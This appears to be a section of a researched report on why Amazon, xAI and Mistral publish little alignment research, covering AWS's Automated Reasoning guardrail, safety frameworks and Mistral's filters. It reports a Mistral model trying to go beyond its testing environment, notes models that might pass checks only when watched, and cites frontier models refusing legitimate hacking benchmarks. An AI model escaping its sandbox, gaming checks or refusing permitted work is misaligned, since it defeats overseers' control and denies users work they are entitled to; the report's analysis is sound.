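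### A filter for any company's model

Bedrock Guardrails provides six safeguards that a business can add to a chatbot, including content filters and checks that an answer matches its source material. According to AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), businesses can use the safeguards with models on Bedrock or models they get elsewhere, such as OpenAI's or Google's.

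One of the six, Automated Reasoning checks, tests whether an answer follows from a written policy. AWS made it generally available in August 2025. A business uploads a document, such as its rules for approving mortgages, and a language model turns it into logical rules and variables, such as the applicant's credit score. The business can then correct the rules and test them on sample questions.

When the chatbot later answers a customer, three language models each translate the exchange into those variables, separating the facts the customer gave from the conclusion the chatbot drew. If the translations disagree, the system by default reports the exchange as ambiguous. Otherwise the translation goes to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true at once.

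The chatbot's answer is valid if its conclusion follows from the policy's rules and the customer's facts, and invalid if those rules and facts together imply that the conclusion is false. To test for validity, the solver searches for a case in which the rules and facts hold but the conclusion doesn't. If it finds none, the answer is valid. If the conclusion is true in some cases that fit the rules and facts but false in others, the solver returns "satisfiable", which means that the answer could be right or wrong depending on something nobody has stated.

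### The senior at the park gate

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) illustrates the method with a park's admission policy. Entry costs $50, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 per cent off but pay a $10 processing fee for the discount. Visitors can cover up to half the entry fee with credits, which are worth $1 each and sold in packs of five at 60 cents per credit. Anyone who uses credits can get a discount of at most 25 per cent. A 10 per cent tax applies to whatever the visitor spends.

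A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot tells her that she doesn't have enough money.

| Step | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.13 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| What she spends before tax | $32.50 | $32.13 ($23.13 in cash and $9 on credits) |
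| What she spends after tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The chatbot's answer is right if she pays in cash but wrong if she buys credits first. The solver therefore returns "satisfiable" and gives an example of each case, which the chatbot can use to correct its answer. When An and colleagues tested two of Anthropic's Claude models on the same answer, both wrongly classified it as valid.

The check shows that the chatbot's answer doesn't follow from the park's rules, but it can't show why the chatbot gave that answer. A chatbot that overlooked the credits would get the same result as one that was trying to keep pensioners out of the park. A chatbot that answered correctly only because it expected a check would pass.

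Even a valid result covers only what the policy's variables capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The check might accept this if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The product only reports its findings, and the customer's own software handles any blocking.

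### What 99 per cent means

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". An and colleagues report a related figure, soundness, which is the share of all decisions in which the system did not wrongly approve an answer. They ran 563 test examples three times each, using policies that no person had corrected, and compared the product with other methods.

| Method | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Soundness |
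|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 10 | 169 | 99.4% |
| Three language models that must all agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% |
| One language model with extended reasoning | 49 | 622 | 97.1% |
| LINC, an earlier method based on logic | 1 | 75 | 99.9% |

The product approved only 15 per cent of the correct answers. About one in 18 of the answers it approved was wrong, which is less impressive than 99.4 per cent. A system that approved nothing would have perfect soundness. An and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they report the share of correct answers approved.

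The product works better when people correct its rules. In a test on an airline's refund policy, staff spent several hours on corrections. This raised the share of correct answers that the product approved from 25 to 45.5 per cent and cut wrong approvals from two to zero, though the test had only 62 cases. In another experiment, a language model used the solver's feedback to revise rejected answers about policies from six businesses. After three rounds, the share of answers judged valid had risen from 9 to 46 per cent.

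A bank might well accept this trade-off. If the check holds back a correct answer, the chatbot can try again or an employee can step in, but a chatbot that wrongly promises a customer an interest-free loan can cause real harm. An and colleagues say customer feedback led them to focus on soundness, because operators with thousands of conversations a day want to know how often a wrong answer will get through.

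### From customers to papers

The business explanation depends on customers wanting guardrails. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) lists the buyers' industries as finance, healthcare and legal services. The consultancy PwC helped launch the product and worked with AWS on a version for electricity companies dealing with power cuts.

Work on the product then leads to research papers, as the business explanation predicts. An and colleagues name the product in their abstract and describe it as the first guardrail from a major cloud provider to include automated reasoning. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted a version of the paper that November, three months after the launch. *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on AI agents in finance, also cites Bedrock's checks as a practical use of the technique.

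*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir et al., 2026), a related paper, comes closer to alignment research by applying similar logic to a model's written reasoning instead of its final answer. The method translates each step into formal logic and identifies the premises it depends on. Four of the AWS researchers on this paper also worked on the product paper, so the guardrail project may have led to research on how to oversee a model's reasoning. But the method checks whether an argument is logical, and a model with bad aims could argue for them logically. The written steps may also differ from the computation that produced the answer.

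In a 2026 post on Amazon's website, chief executive Andy Jassy said AWS's AI revenue was running at more than $15 billion a year and gave Bedrock's selection of leading models as one reason customers choose AWS. That figure covers far more than guardrails, but it shows how much money depends on customers being able to use many developers' models safely. If a bank stopped trusting one model on Bedrock, AWS could sell the bank another. Research on aligning Nova would directly improve only Nova, while a guardrail can work with every developer's models. AWS charges for Automated Reasoning checks by the amount of text processed, whichever company made the model.

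Guardrails suit Amazon's business better than alignment research does, but alignment research could still have commercial value. AWS could sell tests that show which models deceive users under pressure, or monitors that detect when an agent pursues something other than its task. Both would work with many developers' models. Google has a cloud business and also supports alignment teams, so selling guardrails doesn't prevent a company from doing alignment research.

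### Alignment in the safety framework

Amazon's frontier safety framework commits the company not to release a model that crosses certain capability thresholds unless it has adequate safeguards. Amazon defines these thresholds as capabilities that could seriously harm the public "if misused". A model crosses the first if it could guide a non-expert through making and using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It crosses the second if it could help a moderately skilled attacker find and exploit valuable new software flaws.

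The third threshold is for a model that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous new models. It comes closest to covering loss of control, but Amazon's examples of the resulting danger are better weapons and cyberattacks. None of the three thresholds covers a model that deceives its developers or resists correction.

Amazon does discuss alignment elsewhere in the framework, but mostly as a way to get a model to meet product standards. Under "Alignment Training", it describes training models on examples and human feedback until they meet its goals for responsible AI, including safety and security. It describes guardrails as a way to respond quickly to "gaps in model alignment". Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) even counts tuning the filters for privacy and profanity as a way to increase alignment with the company's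 design goals. Most alignment researchers would not call this alignment, because filters don't change the model.

Amazon's framework has no loss-of-control threshold, but this is weak evidence about the company's research priorities. In December 2025, METR listed misalignment or loss of control among the threats covered by the frameworks of Google DeepMind, xAI and the South Korean company Naver, but not those of Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI still publish a lot of alignment research, while the FLI count includes no publications from xAI.

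Even the companies that cover loss of control have few concrete plans for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. The paper found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" across the group and that most companies described open research questions instead of safeguards.

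Amazon's own staff test its models against the framework. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, by Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues in the Amazon Nova Responsible AI group, reports tests in all three areas on what was then the company's most capable model. Two outside organizations also took part: METR tested the model's ability to automate AI research, and the company Nemesys Insights assessed the weapons risks. This is more than Microsoft did for MAI-Thinking-1, but all three areas concern what Nova Premier can do rather than what it is inclined to do.

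### Awards, university centres and a competition

In the framework, Amazon says it supports "cutting-edge alignment techniques" through its research awards and university centres. It also says that its Trusted AI Challenge competition and its AGI SF Lab in San Francisco help it find promising ways to align its models. If outsiders do the alignment research, a shortage of papers by Amazon's own staff would matter less.

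In May 2026, Amazon announced 68 research awards to researchers at 49 universities in 11 countries (Amazon, 2026). The awards came from six calls for proposals: AI for information security, agentic AI, automated reasoning, cryptography, cybersecurity and abuse prevention, and sustainability. None of the calls was specifically for alignment, although the one on agentic AI could have included some alignment work. Two of them, on automated reasoning and information security, are close to what AWS already sells. This was one round of awards, and Amazon may fund alignment research in other ways.

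The framework mentions centres at MIT and the University of Southern California, the latter on secure and trusted machine learning. Amazon also supports one at the University of California, Los Angeles, that pays particular attention to bias, fairness and accountability. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA and Amazon Announce 2024 Science Hub Awards* (2025) describes eight awards from that centre for research on AI's effects on society. These subjects are important, but studying them doesn't show whether a model would resist being shut down.

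Amazon funded ten university teams for the competition, five to build coding assistants and five to build automated systems to attack them. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes the aim as "safety alignment for AI-assisted software development". The organisers wanted attacks that continue over several turns because developers usually have longer conversations with an assistant than existing tests allowed for. They chose automated attacks because human red teaming is too expensive to do on a large scale. As at Meta and Microsoft, the work was mostly about stopping users from getting harmful output.

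The next round also has ten teams and still covers secure coding. In its rules, Amazon asks the teams building assistants to make them both safer and better at complex changes to web applications. The competition is therefore also useful for product development, which again fits the business explanation.

These programmes can produce good research, but they are a poor substitute for an alignment team. Amazon gives the awards as unrestricted funds, so it can't require the recipients to study Nova. A professor with a grant usually can't change how Amazon trains its next model, and a student team may move on when the competition ends. In-house researchers can test a model as it changes during training and argue for a delay if they find something worrying.

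The AGI SF Lab could do all of this because it belongs to Amazon. But the framework describes no alignment method or result from the lab, and Amazon used the same description of the lab in its G7 report. A mention in a policy document is weak evidence either way about whether the lab does alignment research.

Amazon's wider claims about its research have a similar problem. *Building trust into AI* traces Amazon's responsible-AI work to the team behind its Alexa voice assistant, whose expertise it used when it began to build large models. Amazon says it has since built more than 70 tools and "funded or published" over 500 papers. The paper count combines Amazon's own papers with those it funded, and responsible AI covers fairness and privacy as well as safety, so the count could include dozens of alignment papers or hardly any.

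### Whether Anthropic does the work instead

Amazon has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. It also sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, so if alignment research makes Claude more trustworthy, Amazon benefits both as an investor and as a seller. One could argue that Amazon therefore doesn't need its own alignment researchers.

But this arrangement doesn't cover Amazon's own models. Unlike Microsoft in the years when its agreement with OpenAI restricted it, Amazon trains a whole family of general-purpose models, called Nova. Amazon can use Anthropic's papers to work out how to test Nova for deception, but someone with access to Nova has to run the tests and act on the results.

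Asianet Newsable's *AI Security Debate* reports that Amazon has major financial and technical partnerships with both OpenAI and Anthropic. This makes a strict division of labour with Anthropic less likely, but it strengthens the business explanation. A company that earns money from several competing developers has good reason to make products that work with all of them, and can leave each developer to align its own models.

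Nova's lag behind the best models may matter as much as either partnership, because Amazon's managers could reasonably have expected the first signs of serious misalignment to appear in another company's model.

### What Amazon's leaders have said

Jassy has often discussed AI's risks, but mainly those to businesses and jobs. In January 2024 he called AI both the biggest risk and the biggest opportunity facing companies that year (Williams, 2024, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy says AI is both the biggest risk*). In June 2025 he told employees that generative AI would affect their jobs and urged them to embrace it (Del Rey, 2025, *Andy Jassy is the perfect Amazon CEO*). Neither statement shows what he thinks about AI causing mass harm.

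In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported Anthropic's call for slower development, while the chief executives of Nvidia and Meta distanced themselves from it. Amazon stayed out of the argument for several days, and then a spokesperson said that companies should release models only when they are "ready and safe to use". The Straits Times' *Amazon enters AI safety fray, calls for "rigorous testing," safeguards* notes that Amazon did not support a slowdown. Amazon's emphasis on testing before release fits its safety framework, which sets conditions for releasing a dangerous model. METR doesn't include Amazon among the companies whose frameworks set conditions for halting development.

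Matt Garman, who runs AWS, was more direct two months later. *Get the foundation right* (Moore, 2026) reports that he argued AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to deploy AI boldly. His argument is consistent with thinking that catastrophe is far-fetched, but also with thinking that people would reach for the brake too late. Garman also has an obvious interest in bold deployment, since AWS sells the computing power for it.

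None of these remarks amounts to dismissing catastrophic risk, and a chief executive may avoid the subject because it would alarm customers and shareholders. Amazon's actions are slightly more informative. Its weapons threshold and the outside tests of Nova Premier show some concern about catastrophic misuse. As with Meta, then, a general disbelief in catastrophe does little to explain why the company publishes so little alignment research.

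### Why guardrails came first

The business explanation fits Amazon better than it fits Meta or Microsoft. AWS sells to companies that need to show their chatbots follow the rules. Its researchers write about its guardrail product by name, and customers influenced how those researchers measured success. Amazon probably felt less pressure to do more alignment research because it partners with Anthropic and because Nova lags behind the leading models. Whether a model's weights are public explains little, since AWS can sell guardrails either way.

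The main weakness of this explanation is that all the evidence concerns research Amazon has done. It explains why AWS paid for work on automated reasoning, but not why a company of Amazon's size couldn't also pay for 20 people to study deception in Nova. The shortage of alignment papers is also less certain at Amazon than at the other four companies, because the published comparisons leave Amazon out. If the AGI SF Lab published a run of papers on how its models behave when their inputs suggest nobody is checking, there would be much less to explain.

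## xAI's lack of safety papers and Elon Musk's warnings about AI

Elon Musk has warned for more than a decade that AI could destroy humanity, yet the FLI count includes nothing from xAI, which he founded in 2023. This is evidence against the idea that companies neglect alignment research because their leaders dismiss the danger. xAI has published safety policies, model cards and the instructions it gives Grok, but mostly in response to laws, voluntary commitments and public embarrassments.

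### What xAI has published

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In February 2025, xAI (2025) issued a draft that applied only to models it had not yet begun to develop. It said it would publish an update within three months, but took six. In July, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had launched Grok 4 without a safety report. xAI published its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) on 20 August and its first model card at about the same time.

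The August framework dealt with malicious use and loss of control. To address loss of control, xAI said it would release a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure that Meta also uses. In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, and that xAI did not seem to be thinking seriously about catastrophic risk. xAI's limit is undemanding, but Meta's later example limit, a score of at least 40 per cent, looks even looser if the two companies calculate the score in the same way.

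xAI has since revised its policy at least twice, apparently to keep up with the law. In December 2025, xAI (2025) issued a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* that it described as complying with California's SB 53. In a version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) followed the European Union's code of practice in naming four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

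xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which came out that April, has sections on malicious use and loss of control, followed by an assessment of whether the model could help with weapons, hacking or manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who assessed the earlier Grok 4.1, were unimpressed by xAI's testing. One described "gaping holes", including a lack of data on whether the model could automate AI research.

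The reviewers also complained that nothing in the August 2025 framework tied a breached threshold to a decision about release. In the June 2026 version, which came too late for their assessment, xAI partly addresses this by promising to go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. But the company judges this itself, and its explanation of how it does so contains no numbers.

xAI is more open than most of its rivals about its system prompts, the standing instructions that shape how Grok answers. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only xAI and Anthropic publish theirs.

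None of these publications is a research paper. The FLI count also includes substantial tools, code and datasets, so a company could appear in it without publishing papers. The count might omit papers by xAI's staff on filters or jailbreak defences, but any such papers have attracted little attention. The complaint that companies publish guardrail research instead of alignment research therefore doesn't apply to xAI, which is known for neither.

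### Musk's warnings since 2014

Musk has expressed concern about AI for longer than most company heads. The Future of Life Institute collected all of these examples except the last.

| Date | What Musk said or did |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" and asked for regulatory oversight |
| September 2023 | Told American senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero" |
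| 2024 | Put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 per cent |
| 2024 | Supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety requirements for large models |
| 2025 | Said that in the long term AI would be in charge, not humans |
| Spring 2026 | Told jurors in his lawsuit against OpenAI that AI "could kill us all" |
| September 2026 | Supported Anthropic's call for slower development |

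Two other xAI founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, shared Musk's worries and signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Both have since left xAI.

Musk has warned about the dangers of AI and has run xAI since 2023, but the company still had no publications in the FLI count at the end of May 2026. If leaders' beliefs determined what a company researched, xAI should have produced some alignment research within a year or two. A leader's concern therefore isn't enough to produce such research, so outsiders can't infer from a lack of papers that a company's leaders think catastrophe is far-fetched. Disbelief may still make a difference at companies whose leaders really are dismissive.

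### Whether the warnings reflect his priorities

A defender of the leadership explanation could reply that Musk's speeches are a poor guide to how he spends money and staff time, which is what matters. Musk could also benefit from some of his warnings. He gave one in a lawsuit against a competitor, and a general slowdown could help a company trying to catch up.

But Musk was giving much the same warnings nine years before he founded xAI. He also supported SB 1047 when OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta opposed it, although its requirements would probably have applied to xAI too. Self-interest doesn't easily explain all of this, so he probably does believe that AI could be catastrophic.

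The reply may still be right about Musk's priorities. But explaining the lack of papers by saying that research is a low priority is circular if the lack of papers is the only evidence of that low priority. The explanation needs other evidence of what Musk and his managers cared about.

About two months after Musk's warning to the jurors, xAI wrote in its policy that a superintelligent system "hypothetically might escape the control of its developers", and described the exact scenarios for loss of control as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". This wording is strikingly detached for a risk that the company's founder says could kill everyone, even allowing that lawyers may have wanted caution and that nobody can specify such a scenario precisely.

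### The theory that a truth-seeking AI would be safe

Musk's theory of how to make AI safe may help explain xAI's lack of safety papers despite his warnings about AI. In a television interview in April 2023, he argued that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. xAI still describes its mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI".

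For the argument to work, developers have to train a model whose goal really is to find the truth, and that goal has to lead the model to protect people. Someone who thinks both will happen could see the ordinary work of making Grok more accurate as the main safety work, and see little need for a separate alignment group. Musk's prediction that AI will eventually be in charge supports the same conclusion. If people can't keep control forever, research on keeping it may seem less valuable than giving the AI the right interests.

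Both steps are doubtful. A developer can reward a model for answers that human judges believe to be true, but this may teach the model to say what the judges want to hear. It takes alignment research to find out whether the model has learned to do that or to tell the truth. As for the second step, a model that valued knowledge above everything else might find people interesting and still use them in dangerous experiments or take the resources they need to live.

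A company that relied on this theory would therefore need alignment research more than most. Someone convinced by the theory could still think the research unnecessary, but there is no direct evidence that Musk turned down alignment research for this reason.

xAI also writes in its policy on misuse that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests" even without training data specifically about safety, which it calls "incidental alignment". It still trains models to refuse, gives them safety instructions and filters questions about weapons. But a company that expects some alignment to emerge without such work has less reason to fund research on it.

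### The people who worked on safety

xAI has had safety staff. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety efforts, announced his departure on 10 February 2026, a day after Wu announced his. Their exits left six of the original 12 founders, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Norman Mu, who had led a safety team there, also left. In a farewell post on X, he listed the team's milestones as xAI's first official risk framework, its first model cards and its first rounds of safety training. He mentioned no research papers.

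Some former employees gave The Verge, a technology news site, a much harsher account. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, this person said Musk had pushed to make the model less restricted because he saw safety measures as censorship.

The sources were anonymous and may have had grievances, and "zero safety" is hard to reconcile with the system card xAI published two months later. But the claim about censorship, if true, would explain much of the contrast between Musk's warnings and xAI's lack of safety papers. A person can fear that AI will kill everyone and still dislike rules about what a chatbot may say, since these are different problems. If Musk associated safety staff mainly with content rules, he may also have cut or discouraged the people most likely to study alignment.

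Musk disputed the criticism, saying that some people had left in a restructuring meant to "improve speed of execution" and that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), a page on a cryptocurrency exchange's website. Making everyone responsible for safety can be a sensible way to build a product, because engineers can't leave problems for another department to find. But engineers with launch dates to meet are unlikely to write papers, so the approach is poorly suited to producing research.

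A former engineer, Devin Kim, has since sued the company. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim claims he repeatedly told his supervisors they were failing to prioritise safety. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could give a planned presentation on safety to its leaders. If Kim's allegations are true, at least one employee wanted to do more safety work and managers stopped him.

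In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. It also found no mentoring, grants or special model access for outside safety researchers, and no public plan for monitoring xAI's models when staff use them internally. xAI answered the institute's late-2025 survey but not the 2026 one, so a team could exist without the institute knowing.

xAI may also do alignment work that it doesn't publish. In its June 2026 framework, xAI says its approach to loss of control centres on scalable oversight, training against deception and sycophancy, and testing AI agents in closed environments. The company gives no methods or results there, however, and the accounts of former staff make a large hidden programme unlikely. xAI probably runs some tests of this kind before a release, which is closer to what Mu described.

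### What followed Grok's failures

Grok's public failures are a test of whether harm from a product leads to research. In February 2025, an unauthorised change to the system prompt caused Grok to censor political content. Another in May caused it to make racially charged statements. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI responded by publishing the prompts and promising to keep them up to date. The institute gives the latest update as December 2025.

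Publishing the prompts lets outsiders see what xAI tells Grok to do. But the incidents also raised the research question of how easily a few lines of instruction can override what a model learned in training. This question matters particularly to a company that relies on its model being truth-seeking. xAI was well placed to study it, but no known paper followed.

Around the start of 2026, users had Grok make sexualised images of real people, including minors, which caused an international outcry. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers cited this when they gave xAI a failing grade for current harms. No prominent research on preventing such images followed, and such abuse isn't one of the four main risks in the June 2026 framework.

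Product harm evidently isn't enough to make a company publish trust-and-safety research. Amazon's researchers had a guardrail to promote, and Microsoft's large red team had years of results to report, but xAI has no comparable guardrail business. Its government customers don't seem to have created demand for published safety research either. xAI won a US defence department contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the institute notes that the company has publicly emphasised what its models can do for soldiers more than safeguards or limits.

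### Changes of ownership and legal form

xAI was a benefit corporation for about a year. In April 2023 it adopted a legal purpose of having "a material positive impact on society and the environment", and in May 2024 it dropped that status. It nevertheless continued to call itself a benefit corporation in court documents until at least May 2025, the Future of Life Institute reports.

The FLI count has no xAI publications from 2023, when the company was a benefit corporation, so losing that status can't have ended a safety research programme. The company's public-benefit purpose was also so broad that xAI could have claimed to meet it by making a useful chatbot.

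SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 at a valuation of about $250 billion. The acquisition came too late to explain the lack of safety papers in the previous three years, but it could affect whether xAI publishes them in the future. Fortune linked the founders' departures to Musk's plans to take SpaceX public, and investors may want faster growth.

### The race to catch up

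xAI started more than seven years after OpenAI. In July 2025, Fortune reported that the Future of Life Institute counted Grok 4 among new frontier systems with major gains in capability. If xAI had neglected alignment only because its models were too weak for it to matter, the company should have begun publishing alignment papers once it caught up. It had published none by May 2026, though ten months is a short time to start and finish new research.

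People inside xAI may not have felt that it had caught up. One of The Verge's sources, cited in Futurism's *Safety Last*, described the company as "stuck in the catch-up phase" and unable to make a clear advance over OpenAI or Anthropic. Musk's stated reason for the restructuring was speed of execution, which also suggests that the company still felt behind. On this account, xAI's position in the race mattered more for its effect on how staff spent their time than for what its models could do.

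The best explanation is that xAI organised itself around catching up with other labs, and its small safety staff worked on what was needed for releases or required by regulators. Nobody seems to have had both the job of doing alignment research and enough support from managers to publish it. Musk's reported dislike of restrictions probably made it harder to build an alignment team, and the departures of early 2026 will have made it harder to recruit one.

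Musk's fear of AI may have added to xAI's hurry. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous, and that rivals will build it carelessly, has a reason to reach the frontier before them. However, much of the evidence about life inside xAI comes from people who left unhappy, which weakens this account. Musk's support for slower development should provide a better test. If the leading companies slow down and xAI still publishes no alignment research, a lack of time will be a much less convincing explanation.

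## Mistral's few safety publications and its leaders' views on risk

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, says AI could kill everyone. Arthur Mensch, who co-founded Mistral in 2023 and runs it, says such warnings are often a distraction. Each company has a total of zero in the FLI count. Mensch's stated views match his company's lack of research, while Musk's do not, so Mistral is the best of the five companies for studying whether dismissing catastrophic risk affects how much safety research a company publishes. But Mistral's lack of research could also be due to its argument for leaving safety to its customers, or to its small size for most of its history.

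### Two filters in three years

Mistral AI published about 80 posts on its news page between September 2023 and August 2026. Going by their titles, two were about safety, and both announced filters.

The earlier filter, from November 2024, is a moderation service that Mistral was already using in its chatbot, Le Chat. It runs on a version of Ministral 8B, one of Mistral's small models, according to Silicon Republic's *Mistral AI launches new API for content moderation* (2024). The classifier reads the latest message in the context of the conversation and scores it against nine categories. Most are standard, such as hate, violence and self-harm, but it also flags medical, financial and legal advice, which many businesses don't want a chatbot to give. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) reports the classifier's performance on an internal test set, so outsiders can't easily check the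 results.

The current version has 11 categories, including jailbreaking. Customers can set a threshold for each category and have Mistral reject any request that exceeds it. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* explains that this automatic blocking applies only to what users send. To screen the model's replies, customers have to send them to the classifier separately.

Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August 2026, is a more substantial piece of research. It is a small open-weights classifier that judges text and images against a rule the operator writes as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" The model produces one raw score for "yes" and one for "no", and the software converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

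score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

Raw scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" give 0.88. By default, anything above 0.5 counts as a "yes".

The researchers trained Shieldstral on about 54 million examples, most of them from public datasets. To teach it fine distinctions, they had a language model rewrite harmless sentences so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one. They paired each rewritten sentence with two questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", so the classifier had to distinguish between the questions, not just recognise that the sentence was unpleasant.

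*Shieldstral* (2026) reports an average F1 score of 84.9 per cent on text and 83.8 per cent on benchmarks with images. F1 combines the share of harmful items a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The model scored 91.3 per cent on rules that the researchers designed separately from the training categories, but that figure may be too high because a language model wrote both the training and test examples by similar methods. Meta's Llama Guard already let developers substitute their own categories in 2023, so the advance is mostly in how well a small model can follow unfamiliar rules.

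### What Mistral disclosed about Large 4

Mistral offered a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. The safety claims that drew attention were about hacking. Mistral reports that in its own tests the model refused 96.6 per cent of malicious cyberattack requests, which it calls the highest figure measured for an open model, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The company also acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier, and says it adjusted the safeguards accordingly.

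Before releasing the weights of Large 4, Mistral gave security companies, trusted partners and state institutions a version with less moderation and stronger hacking abilities to red-team (Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*). This is serious work on misuse, and more than Mistral was known to have done for earlier models.

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Reuters that Large 4, nicknamed Le Chonk, had tried to go beyond its testing environment. He said Mistral had expected this and was able to prevent it, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*. Alignment researchers would want to know how often the model tried, what task it was working on, and whether it tried less often when it had reason to think it was being watched. By Stock's account, Mistral has seen behaviour worth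 studying, but his brief remark isn't evidence that anyone there is studying it.

Mistral has published little safety research of either kind. Its trust and safety work consists of one detailed paper, a moderation service and some recent work on cyberattacks, and it has no well-known alignment paper. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also found no plan for monitoring the models Mistral's own staff use, and no grants or mentoring for outside safety researchers. FLI's count stops two months before Shieldstral came out, but Shieldstral is a general content filter and probably wouldn't have qualified.

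### Mensch on God, bioweapons and lobbying

Mensch's views on risk have been consistent since at least 2024. That year he told the investor Elad Gil that the discussion of existential risk, including the claim that language models could help create bioweapons, was "ill defined" and had little scientific evidence behind it. In April 2024 Business Insider quoted him as saying, "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God." He added that as a strong atheist he didn't believe in AGI.

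In February 2026 Mensch told *Le Monde* that warnings about extreme risks were often "distraction tactics". He argued that some large companies exaggerate the danger to win regulations that would protect them from smaller competitors. He said the biggest risk in the near future was AI's influence on how people think and vote. The Future of Life Institute collected these remarks. After several heads of American AI companies warned of an existential threat in September 2026, Mensch again dismissed the argument as self-serving, Cybernews reported.

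His co-founder Guillaume Lample has talked more about who controls AI than about catastrophe. "We don't want AI to be controlled by only a couple of big labs," he said when Mistral launched an earlier family of models in December 2025, as quoted in *Mistral closes in on Big AI rivals*.

The complaint about self-interest may be fair, but a danger can be real even if a company exaggerates it for profit. Mensch's point about evidence is stronger, though newer evidence has weakened it. In 2026 Meta couldn't rule out that one of its models, before safeguards, had reached Meta's "high" risk level in chemistry and biology. Mistral's admission about cyberattacks also suggests that it now takes at least one kind of serious misuse more seriously than Mensch's remarks imply.

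Mensch considers political persuasion the biggest near-term risk, but Mistral has published nothing prominent on it, which suggests that his beliefs don't determine what the company studies. His doubts about catastrophe may explain why nobody at Mistral pushed for alignment research, but the company doesn't seem to fund safety research on the risks he does believe in either.

### The case for leaving safety to the deployer

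In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Mistral an F, the lowest score of the nine companies it assessed. Mistral replied that the institute's approach penalises open-source efforts. The company said that because its models are open-weight, businesses decide how to fine-tune and deploy them and can add the safety controls they need. In a statement to Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it also objected to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

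The reasoning behind this is that whether an answer does harm often depends on who receives it and why. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) points out that the same content can be fine in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform. The organisation running the model knows its users, while the developer usually doesn't.

Suppose an engineer at an electricity company thinks she has found a flaw in the software that controls its substations. To convince her managers, she needs a program that exploits the flaw. A criminal would ask for the same program in the same words, so a cautious AI developer trains its model to refuse both. Her employer can better judge whether to allow the request, because it knows who she is, can run the model on its own machines, and can keep a record of what she does.

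Mistral has some evidence that this problem is real. It reports that Large 4 solved 93 per cent of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused parts of the work (ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*). The company also argues that losing access to a closed model during a cyberattack makes a customer less safe.

The other half of the position is that outsiders can examine an open model, so they don't have to trust its developer. Zuckerberg made a similar claim about Llama in his 2024 essay. The argument has some merit, because researchers outside Mistral can retrain its models, study their internal computations and publish what they find without asking permission.

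### Why released weights are a problem for this argument

Making the deployer responsible works when the deployer is an electricity company, which has a reputation to protect and answers to regulators. But anyone who downloads the weights can become a deployer, including a criminal gang, which won't install Shieldstral. A small amount of further training can remove a model's refusals, so the 96.6 per cent figure applies to the model as Mistral released it and may not apply to an attacker's copy. If Mistral later finds that the model is more dangerous than it thought, it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

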